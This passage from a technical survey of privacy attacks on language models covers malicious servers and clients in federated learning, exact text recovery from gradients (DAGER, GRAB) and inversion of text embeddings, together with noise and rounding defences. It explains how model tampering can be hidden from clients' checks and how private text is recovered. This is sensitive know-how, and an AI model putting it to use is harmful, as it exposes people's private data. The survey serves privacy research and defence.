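A malicious server gets nothing from clients that refuse to train on a suspicious model. Added components are the easiest changes to find. The module in the radiology experiment added about 193,000 parameters, or 1.4% of the model. Parampottupadam and colleagues say a client could detect it by counting parameters or comparing the model with a published signature, but that current production systems require neither check.

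Changes to the parameters alone are harder to spot than changes to the architecture. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* calls architecture changes "unrealistic and conspicuous", and presents an attack that works on batches of any size and alters only the parameters. A client that checks only the architecture would miss both this attack and Decepticons.

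Altered parameters can still leave traces. Decepticons repeats the same weights across many rows and makes some weights abnormally large, and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that a client could look for either sign. They argue that an attacker could add a little noise to the repeated weights or avoid the extreme ones, so clients would always be looking for the previous attack. This is plausible, but they discuss these disguises only briefly, and it is unclear how much less text an attacker would recover by using them.

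Clients could also test how well the model predicts text. Decepticons starts from random weights and overrides normal attention, so the altered model should predict badly. If training was already under way, a client that tried each new model on its own data before computing a gradient would probably see the loss jump. To pass this test, an attacker would have to hide the mechanism inside a model that still worked, which is harder than adding noise to some weights.

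The timing of the check also matters, because a server can send an altered model to a chosen group in one round and unaltered models in all the others. The next update overwrites the altered model, so clients can't detect it later unless they kept a copy. Fowl and colleagues add that an intruder or a disgruntled employee with brief access to the server could do the same. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* is probably right that tampering leaves anomalies, but clients can protect themselves this way only if they check every model before training on it.

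### A client that makes the model memorise

In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who is one of the clients. The clients use FedAvg, so the attacker receives the shared model in each round but no gradients. The attacker wants secrets such as phone numbers, card numbers and passwords, and knows the kind of text that comes before them. That knowledge is realistic for standard messages, such as automated emails containing a verification code.

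The attack relies on a pattern in how models change during fine-tuning. Ordinary English changed GPT-2's layers fairly evenly, while text full of numbers, addresses and login details mainly changed parts of the last few layers. The attack uses this pattern as follows:

1. The attacker fine-tunes one copy of the original model on ordinary sentences and another on the same sentences plus invented secrets. It saves the shared model from the rounds in which it takes part, and looks for those whose sensitive layers have changed like the second copy's. These are probably rounds in which a victim took part.
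2. It exaggerates the changes in those layers so that the model memorises the secrets more strongly. The simpler method pushes the weights further in the direction they have already moved. The more effective one trains a small network to predict how secrets change the weights.
3. It prompts the tampered model with the start of a sentence and takes the three most probable continuations. Rashid and colleagues count a success if one of them contains the secret exactly.

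Attackers benefit from identifying the rounds that included a victim because a shared model gradually retains less of a client's text while that client is absent. In tests with 700 rounds, each involving 20 of 100 clients, the attacker found 86% of the rounds that included a given victim. About 82% of the rounds it flagged were correct.

In the passive version of the attack, the client tampers only with its saved copies of the model after training. In the active version, it also mixes the tampered weights into the updates it submits during training, which repeatedly reinforces the shared model's memory of the victim's text. Each version can use a cooperating server that identifies the victim's rounds and provides the victim's own updates.

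Rashid and colleagues inserted 200 invented secrets into Wikipedia text and compared their attack with Decepticons. The table shows how many secrets each attack recovered.

| Attack | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Client alone, passive | 111 | 88 |
| Client alone, active | 124 | 95 |
| Client with server's help, passive | 123 | 99 |
| Client with server's help, active | 139 | 110 |
| Decepticons (malicious server) | 137 | 42 |

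The comparison favours the client in one respect, because the client already knows how each sentence begins, whereas Decepticons recovers whole texts from a single round without that knowledge.

For a test on real data, Rashid and colleagues picked out 125 private sequences in the Enron emails. The active attack with the server's help recovered 80 of them (64%) from Gemma-2b, a newer and larger model that they added in a later revision. In their tests of defences, a client acting alone, without the server's help, recovered 67 of the 125 when there was no defence.

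The Enron emails may have been easier to recover because more than half of the 125 sequences occur at least twice, and models memorise repeated text more readily. Gemma may also have seen some of the emails before the experiment, since they have been public for years. To rule this out, Rashid and colleagues wrote the 200 invented secrets by hand, and the same attack recovered 142 of them (71%) from Gemma. Tampering also helped less on the real emails, where the passive attack did only about as well as prompting the untampered models from the victim's rounds.

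Unlike gradient inversion, this attack recovers only what the model has memorised, and only if the client can guess the words that come before the secret. But the client doesn't need to see anyone else's update. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, since every client must still receive the combined model.

This attack is also harder for the other clients to notice. The passive version changes nothing they receive. The active version alters the shared model, but the server averages the tampered update with everyone else's, and in Rashid and colleagues' tests the tampering hardly affected how well a model predicted ordinary English. A client that tested each new model on its own text would therefore be much less likely to catch this attack than Decepticons.

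## Exact recovery from gradients, 2024

DLG, TAG and LAMP adjusted a guess until its gradient came close to the client's, and they usually got some words wrong or out of order. *DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) instead tests whether each token in the vocabulary fits the gradient of an attention layer. With this test, an honest-but-curious server can recover whole batches of text almost perfectly, as long as the batch does not contain too many tokens.

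### What an attention gradient contains

An attention layer multiplies its inputs by three weight matrices to produce what are called queries, keys and values. For the queries, Q = ZW, where Z has one row for each token in the batch and d columns. The gradient of W is then:

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's input vectors, with weights given by ∂L/∂Q. The same formula holds for keys and values. A single column is the kind of sum that Decepticons altered the model to separate, but the gradient has d columns, each weighting the same vectors differently. If the batch has b tokens and b is smaller than d, all these columns lie in a space of at most b dimensions, which makes the gradient a low-rank matrix.

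Petrov and colleagues prove that the columns span exactly the same space as the input vectors under two conditions:

1. The batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension (b < d).
2. The matrix ∂L/∂Q has rank b, which means that no token's row of weights is a combination of the other tokens' rows.

The second condition fails if a token does not affect the loss, because its weights are all zero and its vector never enters the gradient. In next-token training, DAGER misses the last token of each text for the same reason that the word lists from embedding gradients missed it.

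The low-rank result came from *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024), which had used it to recover batches exactly from ordinary linear layers. The space alone doesn't determine the inputs, since infinitely many sets of vectors span it. SPEAR finds the right set using a pattern of zeros that ReLU, a common activation function, leaves in the gradient. DAGER doesn't need this pattern. Because text is discrete, the attacker only has to check which of a finite list of token vectors lie in the space.

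### The span test

For a candidate vector z, the attacker computes its distance from the space spanned by the gradient's columns:

distance(z) = ‖z − proj(z)‖

Here proj(z) is the point in that space closest to z. A token from the batch should have a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors.

Suppose d is 3 and the batch contains only "fever", with the vector (1, 0, 1), and "cough", with the vector (0, 1, 1). If their rows in ∂L/∂Q are (2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 2), the gradient's columns are (2, 1, 3), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 2, 3). Neither token's vector is among these columns, but in each column the third number is the sum of the first two. The columns therefore lie in a plane, and the attacker can check which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors in that plane.

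| Candidate | Vector | Distance from the plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | Correctly accepted |
| cough | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | Correctly accepted |
| cancer | (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 | Correctly rejected |
| rash | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | Wrongly accepted |

"Rash" passes by accident because its vector is the sum of the other two. It had to meet only one condition, that its third number equal the sum of its first two. With 16 tokens in 768 dimensions, a wrong vector would have to meet 752 independent conditions. Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector has zero probability of lying exactly in the space. Because computers round numbers, the attack accepts distances below 0.00001 at the first attention layer and below 0.001 at the second.

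However, real token vectors aren't random, and some wrong tokens pass the first test. In one batch of 32 texts and 391 tokens, the test cut GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to just under 300 possible first tokens, of which 32 were correct. One likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, so vectors from a large batch can combine into one very close to the vector for a real word in the wrong position. Repeating the test at the second layer left only the 32 correct tokens.

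### From tokens to sentences

DAGER first tests every vocabulary entry at every position against the first layer's gradient. This gives a set of possible tokens for each position, and the last position with any possible tokens marks the end of the longest text.

If a batch contains the two notes "patient has fever" and "child has cough", the sets for the three positions are "patient" and "child", then "has", then "fever" and "cough". These sets don't show whether the patient or the child has the fever. To find out, the server uses the second layer, whose input vectors already combine information from several tokens. It runs "patient has fever" through the first layer and tests the resulting vector against the second layer's gradient. This vector passes the test, while the one for "patient has cough" fails.

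In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore build each text one token at a time and discard a wrong beginning as soon as it fails the test. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every vector depends on the whole text, so the server can test only complete texts.

Building sentences from the left takes far fewer tests than testing complete sentences. Suppose a batch has eight sentences of ten tokens, and eight candidates remain at each position. Building from the left takes at most 64 tests per position, or 640 in total, while testing complete sentences could take 8¹⁰, or about a billion. For sentences of 20 tokens, building from the left takes at most 1,280 tests, while testing complete sentences could take about 10¹⁸.

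For BERT, DAGER therefore takes shortcuts. It uses end-of-text markers to work out the sentence lengths, recovers the shortest sentences first and removes their tokens from the sets. It keeps only as many candidates per position as there are texts in the batch and tries at most 10 million combinations.

Many newer models make the search harder still, because they add position information inside the attention layer instead of to its inputs. The first test then gives one set of tokens for the whole batch, with no positions. DAGER can still attack left-to-right models of this kind, with somewhat more computation. But for a bidirectional model, Kalikman and colleagues calculate that the tokens of two 16-token texts could be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways, so they didn't test DAGER on such a model.

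### How much DAGER recovered

Petrov and colleagues tested DAGER on the three collections used for LAMP: CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The models were mostly being trained to classify texts, which reveals less than next-token training. The attacker didn't know the labels or the texts' lengths, and didn't use the gradient of the embedding matrix. The table shows average ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for left-to-right models.

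| Texts | Model | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| CoLA | Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2 | Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

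The abstract reports ROUGE scores above 0.99 and batches of up to 128. Most of the Llama-2 results support this, but two are slightly lower. ROUGE-2 was nearly as high as ROUGE-1 wherever recovery succeeded, so the words were also in the right order. The main exception was SST-2 on GPT-2, where ROUGE-2 was as low as 0.86 even when recovery was perfect, because the scoring program gives one-word texts a ROUGE-2 of zero.

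Earlier attacks did far worse than DAGER on GPT-2. With eight Rotten Tomatoes film reviews per batch, DAGER had a ROUGE-1 of 100, LAMP 6.8 and TAG 6.1. DAGER took 3.5 hours for 100 such batches, TAG about 10 hours and LAMP more than 50. DAGER is faster because it only runs candidates through the start of the model, whereas gradient matching computes a full gradient for every guess.

On BERT, DAGER recovered single texts perfectly, but with batches of eight its ROUGE-1 score fell to 67.8 on CoLA and 37.1 on Rotten Tomatoes. These scores were still better than LAMP's 52.9 and 27.3, but DAGER's search had become very slow, taking 195 hours for 100 batches of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with 83 for LAMP.

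DAGER can also handle long texts. In one experiment, it perfectly recovered single documents from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, on which LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1. Unlike FILM, it doesn't depend on memorised text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs before the attack made little difference.

### How many sentences fit

The hidden dimension limits how much text DAGER can recover from one gradient. In the smallest GPT-2, this dimension is 768. At 16 tokens per sentence, 47 sentences stay below the limit with 752 tokens, but 48 sentences reach it. The gradient's columns can then span the entire space, in which case every token in the vocabulary passes the test and the attacker learns nothing from it.

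This explains why GPT-2's results drop sharply at different batch sizes on different datasets. CoLA sentences are short enough that a batch of 64 fits within the limit, but 64 film reviews far exceed it. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, enough for 255 sentences of 16 tokens or about eight pages of 500 tokens. Larger models therefore leak more text per gradient, even though one might expect a more complicated model to be harder to invert.

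DAGER can still recover some text when the columns fill the space, by discarding the 20 weakest directions and testing candidates against the rest. On CoLA batches of 128, this raised GPT-2's ROUGE-1 from 0 to 30.3. But Li and Li (2026) found in *SOMP* that with long texts or large batches, DAGER often merged texts with similar beginnings or repeated plausible words, so its output could be fluent but wrong. Several 2026 attacks, including SOMP, try to recover text beyond DAGER's limit.

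### Several local steps, LoRA and lower precision

DAGER can also work under FedAvg, despite the several local steps, because the update is a sum of gradients, each built from the vectors of the same texts. If the model changes little between steps, these vectors and the space they span stay almost the same. At the first layer, they don't change at all if training leaves the token embeddings fixed.

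Petrov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 16 film reviews per client. After 40 steps (ten passes through the reviews in groups of four), ROUGE-1 was still 95.4. Doubling the number of passes made no clear difference (96.0), but raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered the score to 84.2. This fits the explanation, since larger steps change the vectors more.

LoRA reduces the resources needed to fine-tune large models by leaving the original weight matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. The gradient of A has only r columns, where r is chosen by whoever sets up the training, so DAGER requires the number of tokens to be below r rather than below d. With r = 256 on Llama-3.1 8B, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 94.8. The researchers trained the model for three rounds first, because B normally starts as all zeros, which leaves too little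 information in A's gradient during the first few steps.

They describe a LoRA rank of 256 as standard, but many people use much smaller values. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with a rank of 8. At that rank, DAGER would need a batch of fewer than eight tokens, so it could not recover even an ordinary sentence. The LoRA result therefore shows that the attack can work, but not that it threatens LoRA training in general.

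Evidence conflicts on how well DAGER works at lower precision. Petrov and colleagues report that it achieves ROUGE-1 scores above 99 at 16-bit precision, for single texts on Llama-3 70B and for batches of 32 on Llama-3.1 8B. Kalikman and colleagues, who include Petrov, later ran DAGER on Gemma-3-4B. Its scores with 32-bit gradients ranged from 93.7 on single texts to 85.8 on batches of eight. It scored zero with BF16 gradients, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

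The two experiments used different models, and 16-bit formats differ in how finely they round. Kalikman and colleagues kept the strict threshold of 0.00001 at the first layer, and BF16 rounding could easily push true tokens past it. Their attack scored 94.5 on BF16 gradients, so rounding had not removed the information needed to recover the text. With a looser threshold, DAGER might score above zero, but it would also accept more wrong tokens.

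### GRAB: guessing what dropout removed

GRAB, from *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, first appeared at a security conference in October 2024. It returns to gradient matching but targets clients that freeze their embedding layers and train with dropout.

Dropout is a problem for gradient matching because the attacker doesn't know which parts of the model were off. Even if it guesses the text perfectly, its gradient won't match the client's unless it uses the same dropout mask, the list of what was on and off. GRAB treats this mask as another unknown and searches for it together with the text:

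minimise the distance between ∇L(text′, mask′) and the client's gradient

The attacker needs to know the dropout rate and where in the model dropout applies, but these are part of the model's design. The attack alternates between two kinds of search:

1. It adjusts the dummy embeddings, the labels and the mask in small steps. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during this search. After 2,000 steps, it replaces each embedding with the nearest token.
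2. It reorders the tokens with beam search. At each position, it tries every token recovered for that text and keeps the four versions whose gradients are closest to the client's. One option is the padding token that fills up short texts, so the attack can also work out where a text ends.

The attack runs for five rounds, and each later round starts the first search from the second search's result. Unlike LAMP, GRAB doesn't use a separate language model to evaluate word order.

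The table compares attacks that try to recover single CoLA sentences from the gradients of a large BERT classifier with frozen embeddings and active dropout. Every attack was given the sentence's label and length.

| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | 51.4 | 7.5 |
| TAG | 61.1 | 8.0 |
| LAMP | 76.4 | 34.3 |
| GRAB without mask search | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| GRAB | 84.8 | 50.2 |

GRAB's whole advantage over LAMP here comes from searching for the dropout mask, which matters more in the large model because that model has more dropout layers. On the standard BERT, GRAB scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1 and 64.3 on ROUGE-2, compared with 75.9 and 36.4 for LAMP.

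The recovered text is often readable but not exact. In one batch of two sentences, GRAB recovered "mary is shorter than five feet." perfectly but reconstructed "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?".

GRAB performed about as well when it was given only the length of the longest text, without the labels or the other lengths. It scored 80.7 on ROUGE-1 for batches of two and 53.8 for batches of 32, compared with 79.3 and 54.9 when it had all the information. Withholding the lengths may even have slightly improved word order, because the attack could no longer cut off a long sentence that it was rebuilding in a short sentence's place.

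Larger batches were harder to reconstruct, with ROUGE-1 at 39.7 and ROUGE-2 at 13.6 for 128 sentences. Even these scores may overstate recovery because, as in *NOIR*, only the best guess for each original sentence counts. With 128 guesses and sentences of five to nine words, some overlap is likely by chance, which a baseline of unrelated sentences would measure.

### Does inversion work only in the laboratory?

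Critics have argued that gradient inversion works only in idealised training. They had good reason, since DLG, TAG and LAMP all ran with dropout off, and LAMP's attacker also knew the labels and sequence lengths.

GRAB's results answer most of this objection for short sentences and small batches. On single CoLA sentences and the standard BERT, its ROUGE-1 was 86.4 in the idealised conditions and 87.7 with dropout and frozen embeddings. LAMP also remained fairly effective in the harder conditions, so the older attacks were less fragile than the objection suggests. Heavier dropout isn't a practical defence, because GRAB still recovered much of the text at a dropout rate of 0.4, when the classifier was already useless.

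DAGER also avoids other idealised assumptions, since it needs no labels, lengths or embedding gradients and works even after several local training steps. Feng and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on GRAB, confirmed that it works on realistic text. On single sentences from the Enron emails, its ROUGE-1 score was 1.00 on GPT-2, 0.96 on Llama-2 7B and 0.90 on Llama-3 8B. On Australian legal texts, the score was between 0.87 and 0.90.

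But they switched dropout off for these tests, and dropout should be a serious obstacle to DAGER. GPT-2 normally applies dropout to the token vectors before the first attention layer, setting random entries to zero. The altered vectors are no longer on the attacker's list, so the true tokens should fail DAGER's test. GRAB works with dropout on, but it recovers text only approximately, and its tests covered BERT-type classifiers, with a gradient sent after every step. Neither attack has been shown to recover large batches near-perfectly under dropout.

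Both attacks also work best when the server sees each client's update separately. If secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, DAGER's limit applies to all the clients' tokens combined. Ten hospitals that each train GPT-2 on five 16-token sentences would exceed that limit, although the server could recover all five sentences from any one hospital's gradient if it saw that gradient alone.

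## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states with less access, 2024–2026

Vec2text needed about five million text-vector pairs for training and queried the victim's embedding model after every correction. Later attacks weakened the protection an organisation might therefore expect from restricting access to the model, hiding which model it uses, or adding noise to its vectors. These attacks usually recovered a text's meaning better than its wording.

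### Copying the embedding model from leaked pairs

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* considers a breach that exposes many vectors but only a few thousand of the texts behind them. The attacker doesn't know which embedding model was used and can't query it, so they build a substitute, called a surrogate.

The surrogate is an existing embedding model with a small linear layer on top. The attacker trains this layer to give the leaked texts nearly the same vectors as the victim's model did, and to preserve the similarities between texts. The attacker then embeds other text with the surrogate and trains a language model to write each text from its vector, as Li and colleagues did. The attacker also trains another network to distinguish surrogate vectors from real ones, and trains the surrogate to make them harder to distinguish. This makes the language model more likely to work on stolen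 vectors.

With 8,000 leaked pairs from OpenAI's ada-002, the attack scored a ROUGE-L of 0.22 on Wikipedia, 0.20 on film reviews and 0.13 on news. A decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone scored 0.14, 0.11 and 0.06. The surrogate helped, but scores this low usually mean that most of the wording is missing. The choice of surrogate made little difference, so hiding the name of the embedding model would not have stopped the attack.

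The attack worked much better on clinical notes. Using 4,000 leaked notes, it recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases from the first sentences of other notes, while the decoder without a surrogate recovered 8% of ages and 19% of diseases. The surrogate added little for patients' sex, which was recovered 99% of the time with it and 95% without it.

However, the published examples are odd. The attack recovered rare abbreviations such as "pcm/icd" exactly but changed "history" to "past". In another note, its only errors were changing "female" to "woman" and "altered" to "different". The researchers had enlarged the leaked set by having a language model rewrite the texts, apparently changing about two words in each. If the leaked set contained some of the test notes, or very similar ones, the decoder may have been reproducing these rewritten copies from memory. Checking the two sets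 for overlap would help settle this.

### Aligning two vector spaces with a few pairs

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of leaked pairs to 1,000 or fewer. Their attacker first trains a decoder on 150,000 public texts, using vectors from its own embedding model. This takes about three hours on one graphics processor and doesn't involve the victim. The attacker then looks for a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into its own:

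minimise ‖E_V · W − E_A‖²

Each row of E_V is a leaked vector, and the corresponding row of E_A is the attacker's own vector for the same text. A standard formula gives the best W in one step. The attacker then multiplies every other leaked vector by W and passes the result to its decoder.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN's ROUGE-L ranged from 38 to 46 out of 100 across six embedding models, including 41 for two commercial OpenAI models. The decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, so a better decoder might improve the attack more than a better W. Vec2text scored at most 17 with the same 1,000 pairs, but it was designed for thousands of times as many.

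The formula suggests that Chen and colleagues' attack with a single leaked pair recovered almost nothing, although they describe it as partly successful, with a ROUGE-L of about 10. With one pair, W turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the attacker's own vector for the leaked text, so the decoder gets almost no information about which text to recover. Random vectors scored 7 in the same experiment, so much of the 10 probably came from common words. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20, which is better evidence of a leak.

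Names and numbers were harder to recover. Even with 1,000 pairs, the F1 score for named entities was 20% to 24%. ROUGE-L fell to 15 to 22 when the decoder had trained on text from a different source.

### Translating vectors without any pairs

An attacker may steal vectors without getting the matching texts or access to the model that made them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates such vectors into the space of a model the attacker can use. The method is based on the hypothesis that embedding models arrange texts in similar ways, even if their vectors look unrelated.

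Vec2vec converts vectors from both models into a shared internal form and back out into either space. It learns to do this from two separate collections of vectors, without knowing which texts they represent. Training rewards a translation for three properties:

- The translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from the target model's real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
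- Texts with similar vectors before translation should have similar vectors afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia text, with a million passages for each model. To test a translation, they looked for its nearest neighbour among 8,192 vectors from the target model, one of which represented the same text. The table shows how often the nearest vector was the right one. The figures in brackets are the average cosine similarities between the translations and the right vectors.

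| Translation | Wikipedia, untranslated | Wikipedia, translated | Clinical notes, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% (0.80) | 60% (0.74) |
| GTR to GTE | 0% | 93% (0.87) | 12% (0.84) |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% (0.83) | 1% (0.82) |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% (0.89) | 100% (0.85) |

GTE and Stella vectors already matched without translation, so the result for that pair is less impressive than it looks. The other three translations show that vec2vec can connect spaces with nothing obvious in common. On clinical notes, the cosine similarities hardly fell, but the number of correct matches often did. One likely reason is that clinical notes resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right vector but even closer to many wrong ones. Such a translation might reveal, for example, that a text is a clinical note about a heart condition without identifying the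 patient.

A real attack would be harder in some ways. Both collections of training vectors came from the same kind of text, but an attacker with a hospital's stolen vectors would have to train on them alongside vectors of whatever text they could find. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An attacker would have to choose among runs without true pairs to check them against.

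Translation produces only vectors, so Jha and colleagues used a search method to recover text from the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. They then asked GPT-4o whether each result revealed information from the original email, which tests whether the meaning was recovered rather than the wording.

An attacker may also be able to identify the embedding model a system uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) did this by sending queries to a search system over public documents. The attacker runs the same queries on its own copy of the documents with several candidate models, and rules out any model that retrieves a different set of documents. Random strings and instructions can be especially useful queries, because different models tend to retrieve different documents for them. The method works only if the attacker has the documents and the right model is among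 the candidates. An attacker who has identified the model may be able to query it directly, and would then no longer need vec2vec.

### Searching without training an inverter

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* introduced ZSinvert, which needs neither leaked pairs nor a separate inverter for each embedding model. It does still need to query the victim's model. The attack works as follows:

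1. A general-purpose language model proposes likely next tokens for a partial text. The attacker embeds each extended text and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the stolen one. It repeats this until the text is long enough.
2. The attacker repeats the search, but now asks the language model for sentences similar to the best text so far.
3. A correction model reads the results and predicts the original wording. The attacker can use its prediction to start another round of steps 2 and 3.

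Unlike in FILM's beam search, the attacker uses the language model's probabilities only to limit which tokens to try, and chooses between them using the stolen vector. The researchers trained the correction model once, on reconstructions from 400 documents, and used it on four embedding models. It doesn't take the stolen vector as input, so it can work with embedding models it wasn't trained on.

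Correction raised token F1 on web passages from 23–59% to 50–60%, but it lowered cosine similarity to the original for all four models because it changed the text without checking the vector.

The researchers describe ZSinvert as needing far fewer queries than vec2text, but this depends on how many texts the attacker wants to recover. At their settings, the attack keeps 30 partial texts and tries 30 next tokens for each, so it can embed 900 candidates for every token it adds. For a 32-token text, that is about 28,000 queries per pass, or about 280,000 for a first pass and nine further rounds. Vec2text needs about five million queries for training but then at most about 3,200 per text, so by this calculation it would need fewer queries in total after about 20 texts. The difference matters for a commercial model that charges per query, but much less for an open model that attackers can run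 themselves.

Raelijohn and colleagues describe a related attack, Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026. A language model again proposes sentences, but the attacker evaluates them mainly with its own embedding model. It compares them with the stolen vector by using a linear map from its own vector space to the victim's. The attacker also sends some sentences to the victim's model and uses the returned vectors to improve the map. Zero2Text thus creates its text-vector pairs during the attack, whereas ALGEN needs leaked ones.

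The table compares what the attacks require. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but its formula also uses the matching texts, so the table lists it as needing pairs of vectors and texts.

| Attack | Queries to the victim's model | Leaked text-vector pairs | Preparation for a new embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Millions for training, then up to thousands per text | None | Train two language models |
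| Surrogate attack | None | 8,000 in the main tests | Train a surrogate and a decoder |
| ALGEN | None | Up to 1,000 | Calculate one matrix |
| Vec2vec | None | None, but up to a million unpaired vectors | Train a translator |
| ZSinvert | Up to hundreds of thousands per text | None | None |
| Zero2Text | Some during each attack | None | None, since it learns the map during the attack |

ZSinvert and Zero2Text need to query the model, while ALGEN and the surrogate attack need leaked pairs of text and embeddings, so stopping all four would require both restricting queries and preventing leaks of text.

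### Meaning without wording

These attacks often recover the facts in a text but not its wording. One web passage said that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. ZSinvert recovered both numbers and the subject in a differently worded sentence. ALGEN recovered a French definition of an organic compound that contains only carbon as the English phrase "a chemical compound composed of carbon".

The gap was largest for the Enron emails that ZSinvert reconstructed without its correction model. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original, depending on the embedding model. The embedding model with the highest rate had the lowest token F1, 22%. One email congratulated a colleague on being promoted to "MD". Its reconstruction was full of errors but contained the congratulations, the promotion and the title.

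These percentages probably overstate how much confidential information leaked. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether a reconstruction revealed any information, so one that got only the general topic right could count. They also didn't measure how often GPT-4 would answer yes when given a reconstruction of a different email.

Recovering the meaning can be enough to expose a diagnosis, but an approximate password or account number may be useless.

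### How noise protects an embedding

An operator can add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing or sharing it. If the random numbers have standard deviation σ and the vector has d entries, the noise has a typical length of:

σ · √d

Adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to each entry of an embedding with d = 768 dimensions typically moves the vector a distance of about 0.28. Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so this is a substantial change, even though each entry moves only slightly.

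*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* tested this protection by running vec2text with ten corrections on noisy GTR vectors. The table also shows the effect on search, measured by NDCG@10. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the ten highest-ranked results are chosen and ordered.

| σ | Search quality | BLEU of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
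| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text wrongly gives 0.1 as the noise level at which search still worked and BLEU fell by a tenth; the table shows 0.001. Noise at 0.01 almost defeated the attack but hardly affected search.

The noise made little difference to attacks that recovered less of the wording to begin with. ZSinvert had a token F1 of 52% on GTR vectors at σ = 0.001 and 54% at 0.01. For ALGEN, noise of 0.01 reduced ROUGE-L on ada-002 vectors only from 38 to 36. Texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors, so an attacker can still tell roughly what a text was about from a moderately displaced vector. Vec2text's high scores depended on much smaller differences between vectors, which the noise obscured.

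At σ = 0.1, where search no longer worked, ZSinvert still had a token F1 of 30% to 38%. Much of this probably came from common words and familiar phrasing, so only part of its usual F1 of 50% to 60% reflects information from the vectors.

### Rounding the numbers

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* confirmed that noise of 0.01 worked well against vec2text, but noted that an operator has to choose the amount carefully. It proposed quantisation as a simpler alternative. This method rounds each entry in a vector to the nearest of about 256 evenly spaced values across the entries' range, so that each entry fits into 8 bits.

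On one collection of arguments, rounding lowered vec2text's BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 and left search quality unchanged at 0.281. On four other collections, search quality changed little, while BLEU fell by between a quarter and two-thirds. BLEU fell least on short questions from Quora, from 35.9 to 27.3.

These drops are surprisingly large for such a small change. If the largest entry in a vector is 0.15, 8-bit rounding moves each entry by at most about 0.0006. In the earlier experiment, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered BLEU by only a tenth. Two different rounding methods gave nearly identical results, so a mistake in one of them is unlikely to explain the drops. The experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on rounding as a protection. The replicators also warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train an inverter on rounded vectors and recover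 some of the lost detail.

### Removing the noise before inverting

The vec2text researchers had also warned that their attacker was not prepared for noise, since its inverter had trained only on clean vectors. In August 2026, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* tested an attacker prepared for noise. This attacker can query the embedding model but gets back only noisy vectors, with new noise each time. It can estimate the noise level, σ, to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

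Simply training vec2text on noisy vectors doesn't work well, because the attack compares the stolen vector with the vector of its latest guess, and both now contain noise. Their difference contains noise of length:

√2 · σ · √d

For σ = 0.01 and d = 768, this is about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for a single vector. Even a perfect guess would appear to be about 0.39 away from the target. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

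The new attack therefore trains a network, called a denoiser, to clean both vectors before comparing them. A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but this attacker has no clean ones. Instead, it uses a formula from statistics that estimates the error from the noisy vector alone:

estimated squared error = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

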